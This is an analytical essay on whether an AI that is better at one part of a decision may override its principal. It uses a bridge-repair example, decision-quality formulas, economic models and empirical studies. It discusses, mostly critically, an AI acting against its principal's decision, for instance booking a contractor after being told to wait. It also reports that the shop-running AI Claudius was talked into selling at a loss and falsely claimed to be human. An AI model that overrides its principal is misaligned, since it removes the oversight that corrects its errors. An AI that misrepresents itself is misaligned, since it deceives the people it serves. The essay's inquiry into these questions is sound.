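# When an AI is better at only part of a decision: weakest links, divided competence and the case for override

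## Decisions made of several kinds of judgment

Most practical decisions require more than one kind of judgment. Whether to operate on a patient or close a village school depends partly on what will happen, partly on specialist analysis, partly on the circumstances of the people affected, and partly on what matters most. A decision whose right answer depends on several kinds of judgment is a composite decision, and each judgment is a component. AI systems raise a particular difficulty because their abilities are so uneven. A system may be much better than the person it works for at one component and worse at another. What does its advantage on one component entitle it to do about the whole decision?

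### An old bridge

A town's works manager is responsible for an old road bridge. An inspection found corrosion in the girders, and she must decide whether to repair the bridge now or wait another year. She asks an AI system that can read the town's maintenance records, draft works orders, write to contractors and post road notices.

Part of what she needs is a factual forecast of how many heavy lorries will cross before next summer and how hard the frosts will be. Both questions have true answers, although nobody will know them until the year is over.

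She also needs a stress analysis to find out what load the corroded girders can bear and for how long. This component is technical. It takes training and method, and a second engineer can check the working.

The decision also depends on local context, meaning ordinary facts about the particular people, place and history that the manager knows but that are not in the files, so the AI may not have been told them. She knows that a dairy on the far bank depends on the road because its tankers have no other way out. She also knows which contractor is reliable, and that the firm with the lowest price walked away from its last job for the town. No record mentions this because the council settled the matter by telephone.

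The last component is a value judgment about how bad a sudden closure would be compared with the cost of the repair. Money spent on the bridge can't be spent on the library roof, and two people who agree on every forecast and stress figure can still disagree about which the town should put first.

The components depend on one another. The stress analysis takes its loads from the traffic forecast, which will be wrong if drivers on that road ignore weight limits. The manager may well know that they do. The harm from a closure depends on who lives on the far side. The bridge is not unusual in this respect. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a proposal for measuring AI systems against the range of human mental abilities, says that complex tasks rarely draw on only one ability.

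The works manager is the AI's principal, meaning the person or body on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it normally follows. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word in nearly the same sense. It distinguishes principals from people whose interests the AI should weigh without taking instructions from them, such as the dairy farmer and the lorry drivers. An AI can also have several principals, trusted to different degrees. In the document, these are Anthropic, the business that deploys the model and the person using it. In the bridge example, the manager can stand for them all.

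### Jagged competence

An AI has jagged competence when it is very good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder to people. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) measure a model's strengths and weaknesses against a human baseline. On their account, a model is perfectly smooth if it beats people by the same margin at everything, or falls short of them by the same margin at everything. They point out that people are uneven too, so a model is jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses lie in different places from ours. A system can therefore match people on average and still have very different strengths and weaknesses, so the works manager can learn very little from the average about any one component of her decision.

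The manager often cannot tell where the AI is weak. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the faults of generative AI as local and opaque, meaning that the AI can be highly competent at one task and error-prone at a similar one, and the user has trouble telling which is which. The AI might analyse a steel girder flawlessly but make mistakes about the stone pier beside it, and present both results in the same fluent report. A model can therefore be very good on average and still be hard to use productively.

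AI systems tend to be strongest at work that is easy to check. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that they perform at the level of human experts in some fields where performance is easy to assess, and lists hard-to-verify tasks among the limitations of current systems. Stress analysis is relatively easy to check. A judgment that a contractor is reliable is much harder to score, and a judgment that the town should accept a certain risk is harder still.

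In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner argued that we should expect AI capabilities to stay extremely uneven. Morris and colleagues lean the same way, but they allow that jaggedness may be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to overcome any relative weakness. Even such a system could still lack local context. The most capable model imaginable would not know about the council's telephone call unless somebody told it or it thought to ask, and skill makes up for missing information only up to a point. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about Claude, which often works with limited context, may not know what innocent reasons could explain something suspicious, and cannot always check a claim or talk it over with a trusted colleague before acting. They add that these limits make Claude's situation different from a human's but do not make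 its reasoning worse.

### From advice to override

An AI that thinks it has noticed something the manager missed can respond in several ways, and failing to distinguish them causes a lot of confusion.

| Response | What the AI does | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Gives its findings and, where useful, a recommendation | It reports that the girders will weaken over the winter and recommends repair now. |
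| Asking | Seeks a fact or a preference that it lacks | It asks whether anyone on the far bank has another way into town. |
| Objecting | Tells the principal that it thinks her decision is wrong, and leaves the decision with her | She decides to wait; it explains why it thinks this a mistake, then drafts the deferral she wants. |
| Declining | Openly refuses to take some part in carrying the decision out | It tells her that it will not write a notice calling the bridge safe for lorries. |
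| Overriding | Acts on its own decision against the principal's | It books a contractor and posts a closure notice although she has decided to wait. |

The important distinction is between declining and overriding. An AI that overrides the manager replaces her decision with its own, whereas one that declines only withdraws its help. Declining may delay her, but her decision stands, and she can write the notice herself or find someone else to do it.

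An AI still overrides a person's decision when it acts on what it thinks she would have decided after more thought. Suppose the manager writes "leave it until next year", but the AI books the contractor because it is sure she would choose repair if she thought about the stress figures for longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a relevant passage from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The passage warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants and so "substituting its own judgment". The model may bring up overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it may not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people that they are being foolish and then let them be foolish.

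This leaves the AI plenty of room to use judgment without overriding anyone. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the same revision, says the company wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. If the manager hasn't said which contractors to approach, the AI can draw up a sensible list without going against any of her decisions.

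Anthropic's guidance draws a similar line. When a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Askell and colleagues want Claude to voice its concerns and then fix it the user's way. If a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask. They generally prefer that Claude raise concerns, seek clarification or decline rather than act unilaterally. They also want it to do so early, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline to operate rather than stop halfway through, and doubts about a road repair are far more useful before the contractor starts digging.

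People sometimes give an AI permission to override them. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) gives the example of self-driving vehicles that intervene, within set parameters, to prevent an accident. The town could likewise fit sensors to the bridge and instruct the AI in advance to close the road whenever the readings pass a limit, even if people disagree at the time. A human body would then have settled beforehand who decides. The case is harder when nobody has given such an instruction and the AI's only basis for overriding people is its better stress analysis.

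### From the better analysis to the last word

The inference under examination is that the AI's decision about whether to repair the bridge should prevail because that decision depends on the stress analysis, which the AI does better than the manager.

Stated this plainly, the reasoning looks weak, but people slip into it easily, partly because it resembles a respectable argument. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out what philosophers call the track-record argument. If a source reliably outperforms you on a question, you are most likely to be right if you adopt its answer outright, since mixing in your own opinion risks making the answer less accurate. This argument is strong when applied to the girders alone. A manager who averages the AI's analysis with her own feel for old steel will probably end up with a worse estimate than the AI's.

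Lange puts limits even on this. He thinks a superior AI's output should be a weighty reason alongside the user's own reasons, not a replacement for them. The AI's authority is also narrow by definition, since a source is an authority only for a particular person, domain, time and goal. The AI may be an authority for the works manager on girder stress without being one for her on the bridge. Lange's grounds for withholding deference include that the question lies outside the AI's validated domain, and that the user has independent reasons which the AI plausibly did not consider. Both apply to a manager who knows about the dairy and the contractor.

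Our habit of judging people has the same effect. When a human engineer can analyse a corroded girder, we reasonably assume that she knows a fair amount about bridges in general, and probably something about contractors and councils, because she will have spent years working among them while she learned the analysis. An AI can do the analysis without that experience. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on abilities that current tests of AI miss, argues that our intuitions about how AI performance carries over from task to task are so far off because AI lacks underlying abilities such as applying common sense and understanding other minds. Morris and colleagues expect users who see an AI do very well at some tasks to overestimate how well it does at its weakest ones, and then to trust it too much.

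An AI's strengths can also hide its weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* uses the term "capability contortions" for the way AI systems use strength in one area to work around weakness in another, which creates a brittle impression of general ability. Something similar could happen in a report on the bridge. Twenty careful pages on the girders might depend on a single line assuming that traffic can take another route, and a reader impressed by the work on the girders is unlikely to question that assumption.

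Sometimes the conclusion is true. If the analysis shows that the girders will fail under the next loaded lorry, no reasonable view of costs or contractors supports keeping the bridge open to lorries. The AI's answer prevails in that case because nothing in the other components of the decision could change it. The AI's superiority at stress analysis gives us reason to believe the finding, and the finding happens to be drastic enough to settle the decision.

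Being better at one part of a decision is ordinarily not enough to make the better decision overall. Suppose the AI correctly finds that the girders will weaken over the winter and decides to repair them now. The manager knows that the only contractor free this season abandoned its last job, and that a half-finished repair would cut off the dairy for months. She could keep the heaviest vehicles off the bridge, let the tankers cross half full, and have a better firm do the work in spring. The AI's decision can be worse than hers even if every figure in its analysis is right. Morris and colleagues describe an extreme version of this as the "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman ability in a narrow domain but lacks the common sense to operate safely.

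The inference holds only if being better at the stress analysis makes the AI's decision about the bridge better overall. Whether it does depends on how the parts of the decision combine and on how good each party is at the other parts.

Even with that premise, the argument would not show whose decision should prevail. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy. He grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He is arguing against the idea that political power belongs to the experts, an arrangement that Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, calls epistocracy. The parallel with the bridge is imperfect. Most citizens, as Estlund notes, never consented to the government over them,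 whereas the works manager chose to consult the AI, though only for advice.

The objection does not rule out override. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to a critic, the same philosopher says that the question is not rhetorical and can sometimes have a satisfactory answer. The objection shows only that superior knowledge is not a complete answer by itself. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* leaves open the further question of whether an AI could ever have authority over a user. If authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, an AI may not qualify, even if people come to treat it as if it did.

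Deciding to override is itself a decision made of several kinds of judgment. Askell and colleagues give the example of an AI that finds evidence of a massive fraud in the middle of a task. Before stepping in, it would have to judge whether the evidence really proves the fraud, whether some other response would be better, whether the good it could do is worth the risk of a mistake, and whether the case truly lies outside its normal working conditions. An AI about to close the bridge without telling the manager faces much the same questions, and its skill at stress analysis helps mainly with the first.

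### Three conditions on override

Anyone who thinks an AI could be justified in overriding its principal needs to explain how much better than the principal the AI has to be, and at what. There are three main possible answers.

- The every-part condition: an AI may override only if it is better than the principal at every component, which at the bridge means the forecast, the stress analysis, the local context and the weighing of closure against cost.
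- The whole-decision condition: an AI may override only if its decision as a whole is more likely to be right than the principal's, whatever the mix of strengths and weaknesses behind it.
- The disputed-part condition: an AI may override only if it is better at the components on which the two disagree, so that if they differ over nothing except the girders, only skill with girders counts.

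## How the quality of the parts determines the quality of the decision

How much the AI's better stress analysis improves the decision about the bridge depends on how the components of the decision combine. A decision has a compensatory structure if strength in one component makes up for weakness in another. It has a weakest-link structure if one poor component makes the whole decision poor, however good the others are. Which of two judges decides better can depend on which structure the decision has.

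### Four rules of combination

Let q₁, …, qₙ be the quality of each component, between 0 and 1, and let Q be the quality of the decision. The simplest interpretation of quality is the probability of being right.

Under the product rule, the qualities multiply:

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Some decisions come out right only if every component is right. To write a good prescription, a doctor has to identify the illness, pick a drug that treats it, set the dose and judge whether the patient will actually take the tablets. Getting the dose right doesn't help if the drug is wrong. Small weaknesses in the components add up quickly. If ten components each have an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole decision will be right only about 60% of the time.

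Under the minimum rule, the worst component sets the quality of the whole:

Q = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)

Suppose four engineers each choose the height of one stretch of a flood wall. The water comes over the lowest stretch, so the town gains nothing from a better choice for any other stretch.

A weighted sum is the compensatory rule:

Q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ, where the weights w add up to 1

It fits decisions in which each component adds its own share of the value. A council choosing a site for a library might judge the price, the bus connections and the floor space. If it misjudges the bus connections, the decision is worse, but good judgment about the price still improves it.

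A veto works on the options. Let S(x) be the score, always above zero, that option x earns on everything else, and let a(x) be 1 if the option passes some test and 0 if it fails:

V(x) = a(x) × S(x)

An allergy rules a drug out, but the absence of an allergy is no reason to prescribe it. Stress analysis of the bridge can likewise rule out keeping the road open to lorries, but a finding that the girders will hold doesn't show that the town should leave them alone for another year. Someone who holds a veto can make two kinds of error, and one probability can't describe both. Passing an option that should have failed may be disastrous, while rejecting one that should have passed may do very little harm if the next best is nearly as good.

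Many decisions mix the rules. The council might strike out every site that floods and then score the rest.

### The AI at 0.99 and 0.40

Suppose the AI is right with probability 0.99 about the facts, 0.99 about technique, 0.95 about values and 0.40 about local context. The works manager is right with probability 0.80 about each. (This is a simplification, because it treats a value judgment as right or wrong in the same way as a forecast.) The table applies three of the rules, weighting the four parts equally in the sum.

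| Who judges | Weighted sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| The manager alone | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| An AI perfect on facts, technique and values | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The better judge for each component | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The AI is more accurate than the manager on average across the components, but the manager is more likely to make the right decision when every component has to be right. Perfecting the AI's three strong components would hardly help, because its decision still couldn't be right more often than its judgment of the local context. A modest improvement in that judgment would help much more. If the AI were right about local context 44% of the time, its decisions would be right as often as the manager's, even though she would still be almost twice as likely to be right about local context.

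If local context carries more than about 31% of the weight, the manager scores higher than the AI on the weighted average too.

The largest gain comes from dividing the work, with the manager judging local context and the AI judging the rest. *Automation Experiments and Inequality (2025)* builds the same step into a formula for a job with two tasks, one of which a machine can do:

Y = (½ (max(L₁, A₁)^ρ + L₂^ρ))^(1/ρ)

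L₁ and L₂ are the worker's abilities at the two tasks, and A₁ is the machine's ability at the one task it can do. For that task, the formula uses the higher of L₁ and A₁. The number ρ sets how easily strength at one task makes up for weakness at the other. When ρ is 1, the formula gives an ordinary average. As ρ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks judges in the same order as the product. As ρ falls without limit, it approaches the minimum. Lowering ρ therefore moves the formula continuously from a compensatory structure to a weakest-link one. If we put both sets of four figures into a formula of this kind, the AI and the manager tie when ρ is about one third.

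The formula also assumes that workers correctly anticipate what the machine can do, so they use it exactly when it is better. The manager can rarely do this, because users struggle to tell where an AI is weak. If she wrongly believes that the AI knows the district better than she does, and leaves local context to it as well, the 0.74 falls back to 0.37.

### When errors overlap or do no harm

The product column is based on the assumptions that errors in different components are independent and that any error spoils the decision. Both assumptions matter a lot here because the results for the AI and the manager are so close.

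Errors are independent when a mistake about one component doesn't change the chance of a mistake about another. If the manager is exhausted or working from the wrong drawings, several of her judgments will probably go wrong together. When the same number of mistakes fall together, her overall record improves, because more occasions have no mistake at all. She would be right about everything 80% of the time (the figure from the minimum rule) if her errors always coincided, but only 20% of the time if no two ever did.

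The AI's result can vary much less, because one component accounts for most of its errors. It gets everything right between 33% and 40% of the time, however its errors overlap. The manager may therefore be twice as good as the AI or clearly worse, and we can't tell which from the four separate probabilities. The result of the divided arrangement is more certain, at between 73% and 80% however the errors overlap.

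When one component depends on another, its figure should be the chance of getting it right given that the earlier ones are right. The stress analysis relies on the traffic forecast, for example, so the AI's 0.99 for technique should mean its chance of getting the analysis right when the forecast is right. The product of the figures is then still the exact probability that every component is right.

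The assumption that any error spoils the decision is often false. The AI may be quite wrong about the contractor who walked off his last job, but if three good firms are free this season the mistake changes nothing. Errors can even cancel each other. Leaving that possibility aside, let s be the share of errors that would change the choice. A component of quality q then has an effective quality of

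1 − s(1 − q)

If half of all errors are harmless, the AI's decision is right with probability 0.68 and the manager's with probability 0.66. They tie when about three in four errors change the choice. The AI leads by 0.43 to 0.42 even if errors about the facts, technique and values always do damage and only one local-context error in ten is harmless. Anyone who cites the AI's poor grasp of local context against its decision therefore needs to know how often a mistake about local context would change what the town does.

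### The O-ring theory

Economists have studied the product rule for decades as an account of how firms make things. The standard source is Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because it launched at a temperature that made one of them, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Expected output in the model is

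E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the firm's capital, α sets how much extra capital adds, n is the number of tasks, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital if every worker performs perfectly. Everything else in the formula multiplies the product of the workers' qualities.

In this model, a worker's quality is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after they do their task, so it reflects how bad mistakes are as well as how often they happen. A worker with a quality of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product otherwise, might always leave it with 95% of its value, or might half the time make a mistake that takes a tenth off its value. Kremer assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent and that a firm can't replace one good worker with several mediocre ones.

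Bottlenecks greatly reduce output in such a model. If everyone in the economy became half as good at machine maintenance and at accounting, output would fall by 75%, even though most workers do neither job. Improving one part is also worth more when the other parts are already good. A firm with excellent people in every other post will therefore bid the most for an excellent person in the last one, so good workers end up working together.

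Likewise, in the bridge example, raising the AI's quality on local context by 0.1 adds 0.09 to its chance of being right overall. The same improvement in the manager adds only 0.05, because her other judgments are weaker. Information about the district therefore helps more when the AI has it than when she does, provided the AI makes the decision.

The way a decision is divided into components makes no difference under the product rule, but it can change an average. In one of Kremer's examples, a waiter's work is treated either as one task with a quality of 0.97 or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the money) with a quality of about 0.99 each. The product is about the same either way, since 0.99 cubed is about 0.97. But in an equally weighted average, dividing the AI's technical work into ten items and leaving local context as one will make the AI look far better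 without any change in what it can do.

Perfecting a few parts also has limited value across a whole economy. Autor's (2026) lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, summarise work by Jones and Tonetti on what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one task can replace another. When it is below one, total output is limited mainly by the weak links, the tasks where productivity is lowest. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and if the elasticity is one half, infinite productivity in software raises total output by only about 2%.

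### What people do with the time they save

So far the manager's quality on local context has stayed at 0.80 whatever else she has to do. In practice, a manager who no longer has to check the stress figures has more time to telephone the dairy. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this. Qualities multiply as in Kremer's model, but each worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes over a task at a given quality, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better.

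Suppose the manager's quality on local context rises from 0.80 to 0.90 once the AI handles everything else. The divided arrangement then reaches 0.84 instead of 0.74. Handing a task to a slightly inferior machine can even improve the decision. If a machine with a quality of 0.78 took over one of her four components, and the freed time raised her quality on the other three from 0.80 to 0.85, the quality of the whole decision would rise from 0.41 to 0.48.

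Gans and Goldfarb derive three results from this mechanism. First, automating one task changes the return to automating others, so it isn't enough to consider separately whether a machine could replace the worker at each task. Second, automation comes in jumps, and a firm may have to automate several tasks together even when machines improve smoothly. Third, workers can earn more after machines take over part of their job, because their remaining tasks are bottlenecks and become more valuable.

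This counts against measuring a job's exposure to AI by averaging over its tasks. Where tasks complement one another, such averages overstate how many workers AI will displace. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a plainer account of the theory, that an average also hides how the exposure is distributed. Two jobs can get the same score when AI can do a few tasks in one and help a little with every task in the other. The AI's average of 0.83 hides a similar difference.

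Handing tasks to an AI can also make a person worse at the tasks she keeps. *Workflows and Automation* suggests that doing one task often makes people better at related ones, so workers may keep doing some work a machine could do in order to stay good at the work it can't. The manager may know that drivers ignore the weight limit because she used to stand on the bridge and count lorries. If the AI takes over the counting, her knowledge of the district may slowly get worse, and the 0.80 that made her the better judge of local context will no longer be accurate. Whether the extra time is worth the lost practice probably varies a great deal between jobs.

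### Why the best judge for each part may not be the best arrangement

When a decision is divided between judges, one has to hand work to another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory in which the drawbacks of these handoffs can outweigh the benefit of giving each step to whoever does it best.

Production in their model is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have an AI attempt it and then check the result, repeating this until the AI succeeds. The AI can also carry out several steps in a row, which they call a chain, and the person then checks only the final output. A chain needs fewer checks, but every step has to succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for the steps. If one check takes time t, the expected time for the chain is t divided by that product.

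One of their examples has three steps. The last column gives the expected time if a person checks that step separately.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do steps 1 and 2 and the AI should do step 3, for a total of 35.4 units. But if the AI does all three, each attempt takes only the 4 units needed to check step 3. About one attempt in four succeeds, so the expected total is 15.6. The AI does step 2, even though it fails at it seven times in ten, because the person then no longer has to do or check the slow first step. Demirer and colleagues prove that, however large the person's advantage on a step, there are possible neighbouring steps for which giving that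 step to the AI lowers the total.

They also find signs of this in how people use AI. In two collections of workflows, AI does consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance, and it is more likely to do a given step when it also does the neighbouring ones. A language model ordered the tasks in the larger collection, but practitioners recorded the order in the smaller one.

Handovers between people add work. Whoever takes over needs to know what the last person did, why, and what state the work is in. How much work this adds depends on when the handover happens. A signed-off specification is easy to pass on, but someone who takes over in the middle of a task has to reconstruct everything the previous worker had in mind. A professor wipes her own blackboard, even though she is paid a professor's rate, because finding somebody else to do it in the middle of a lecture would cost more.

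In the February 2026 version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues work through a small example. The cost of a job is the total skill it demands multiplied by the total time it takes. Three tasks demand skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take times of 1, 2 and 2. When handovers take no time, three specialists are cheapest, at a total of 9, while giving the first two tasks to one worker raises the total to 16. When the handover after the first task takes 3 units of time and the one after the second takes 0.5, three specialists cost 18.5, and giving the first two tasks to one worker costs 18.

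The bridge example would involve two handovers. The AI would pass its facts and stress figures to the manager, who would add the local context and pass everything back for the AI to weigh closure against cost. If something essential gets lost in one handover out of ten, the chance of a right decision drops from 0.74 to 0.60, which is still much better than either of them manages alone. About a quarter of handovers would have to fail before the manager did better by deciding everything herself. The risk of failed handovers is therefore a serious objection to splitting a decision when the judges are nearly equal, but a weaker one when each is very good where the other is poor.

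Local context is probably among the hardest things to hand over. Handover costs in the chaining model partly represent the difficulty of passing on tacit and social knowledge, and the manager may not realise that the council's telephone call is worth mentioning. AI may reduce this difficulty by summarising what each party has done and drafting the accompanying notes. Gans (2026) finds in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that AI can change how firms divide work into jobs by reducing the loss of context, even if it automates nothing.

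### Where decisions differ from goods

A bad seal destroys the shuttle however good the other parts are, but a person can reason badly and still choose well, especially when there are few options. Suppose the town can only repair or wait, and any error in the reasoning turns the choice into a coin toss. The AI then chooses correctly 69% of the time and the manager 70%, so the already small gap between their chances of reasoning without error, 0.37 and 0.41, nearly disappears in their final choices.

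Quantity can also replace quality in judgment, though Kremer rules this out for cooking. Three advisers who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes will reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time, so the manager could strengthen a weak component by asking two colleagues. Facts are also easier to share than a chef's skill. The manager can tell the AI in one sentence that the cheapest contractor abandoned his last job. An AI may score 0.40 on local context just because nobody has told it very much.

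Mistakes are also harder to catch and undo in decisions than in production. The chain that costs 15.6 fails on about three in four attempts, but it works because a person checks the output and the AI can try again. A town can't undo a winter in which the dairy had no road the way a firm can discard a faulty report, and it may never find out whether waiting would have been fine. An AI that overrides the manager also acts without the human check that makes the chain work.

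Averages are also less informative for a single decision. Kremer's firms are risk-neutral, so they don't care whether a worker with a quality of 0.95 always reduces the product's value by 5% or destroys all of it 5% of the time. The difference matters to a town with one bridge, because the second kind of worker could leave it without any.

The economic models also start from a known list of tasks. Demirer and colleagues hold the set of steps fixed and have someone running the firm assign them. But decision-makers often overlook a component altogether. If it never occurs to the AI that tankers need the road, no one's calculation will include its skill at local context, and the product of the remaining components will look excellent. The models also leave out the possibility that a worker takes over someone else's step against instructions. They can help the town decide how to divide the work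 between the manager and the AI, but they assume that the town makes that decision.

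## Cases in which strength in one part did not carry over to the whole

The last section used invented scores of 0.99 and 0.40. Since 2023, researchers have measured how real AI systems with uneven abilities do on whole jobs, and one weak component has often held the result back. This is a reason to distrust the AI's decisions only if the weak component is the AI's own judgment. If a firm writes far more code with AI but releases only a little more software, the AI may have judged everything well while the people reviewing its work couldn't keep up. But if an AI running a shop sells the stock below cost, its own judgment is at fault.

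### The consultants and the jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report the 2023 experiment that gave the "jagged frontier" its name. They gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic work and let some of them use GPT-4. On a set of product-development tasks, the consultants with AI completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced clearly better work. In another task, consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to back, using a spreadsheet of figures and notes from staff interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews pointed to a different answer. On this task, the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it.

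GPT-4 was weak at noticing that the interviews changed what the numbers meant, a skill close to understanding local context. The researchers had picked a task they expected to be beyond GPT-4, so the result shows that such tasks existed but not that they were common. The consultants also made the final choice, so both the advice and their use of it failed.

Models have improved greatly since then. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks, GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts, although the research organisation Epoch AI points out that the economic effects remained muted. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), one of the experimenters, now thinks that the unevenness is no longer a matter of simple errors or made-up facts. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The AI did what he thinks would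 have taken people months, and neither he nor other AI systems found a major error in it. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week website with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The AI fixed each fault within minutes once he complained, but it noticed none of them itself.

Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the AI, his own vague request or a difference in taste. An AI that corrects its faults when somebody points them out can be an excellent assistant, but if it overrides its principal, it loses the person most likely to point them out.

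### More code, but not many more releases

The largest study comparing gains in one part of a task with gains in the whole comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that suggest code as the developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

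The gap between 180% and 30% is slightly misleading. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate how autonomous agents affect releases, because those agents can't release software directly. Even so, the gain shrinks sharply from code to product.

Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. In the two-task formula from the last section, that makes ρ equal to −3, which lies between the product rule and the minimum rule. Suppose coding and everything else in a software project carry equal weight. Then 2.8 times as much coding, with no change elsewhere, raises output by 24%. Unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%.

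The main constraint on releases was the work that people still do after the code exists, such as testing, reviewing changes and deciding what users want. Demirer told Eastwood that people have to step in on some technical and mechanical tasks because AI isn't good at them. He expects AI to ease other bottlenecks, as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. The works manager's memory of which contractor walked off the job is an example of institutional knowledge.

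These figures measure output, though, and are weak evidence of how well the AI judges. The same is true of the researchers' finding that app stores have gained new apps since early 2025 without a matching rise in downloads or reviews. AI may make it easy to build things nobody wants, but people also have limited time for apps, so a good new one may take users from an old one and leave the total unchanged.

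Security work could run into a similar bottleneck. Suppose an AI finds thousands of flaws in a piece of software, but the maintainers have time to repair only a few hundred. The AI's reports would still be correct even if the maintainers had no time to read them, but most would make no one safer until somebody repaired the flaws.

In some products, a weak part does less damage to the whole. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI on advertisements for a think tank. The teams made 11,024 advertisements. The researchers had people rate them, then ran them on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times. Teams with an AI made 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, but teams of two people produced better images. On X, the two groups' advertisements performed about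 equally well overall. Better text apparently made up for weaker images, as in a compensatory structure.

### An AI runs a shop

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The AI, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers.

Claudius, the AI running the shop, did parts of the job well, but the shop lost money. When somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found suppliers. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. Employees also talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

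Claudius could search, write and calculate well enough to run a shop. But it was much worse at distinguishing what a customer wanted from what was good for the business, and its other skills could not make up for that. If an AI adopts the aims of whoever is talking to it, that weakness affects almost every decision it makes, because almost all of them involve somebody who wants something.

In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the shop had newer models, better tools and more rules, including a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, the shop became profitable, but Claudius could still be manipulated and make legal errors. It supported a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until a member of staff pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures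 since 1958.

Because the models, the tools and the rules all changed, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better judgment. The rules did remove some of the need for judgment. An AI that must look up the cost before naming a price no longer has to judge whether the price sounds too low. The town could do much the same by requiring the AI to ask the manager about access before it recommends any closure.

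Both phases also used models that are now old. In November 2026, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time each month. It screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, and designed a service to tell equipment sellers about public projects before they went out to bid. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped the experiment before the launch because he worried that the business would take people's money and give them something poor in return. The planning was clearly far better than anything Claudius did, but Fable 5.2 never had to respond to customers asking for discounts.

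### Whole jobs at a client's standard

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI can complete a whole paid project. The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects range from architecture and animation to data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and pass it only if a paying client would accept it.

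When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced its benchmark, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, nearly twice the rate of the next best model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer models have come out since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

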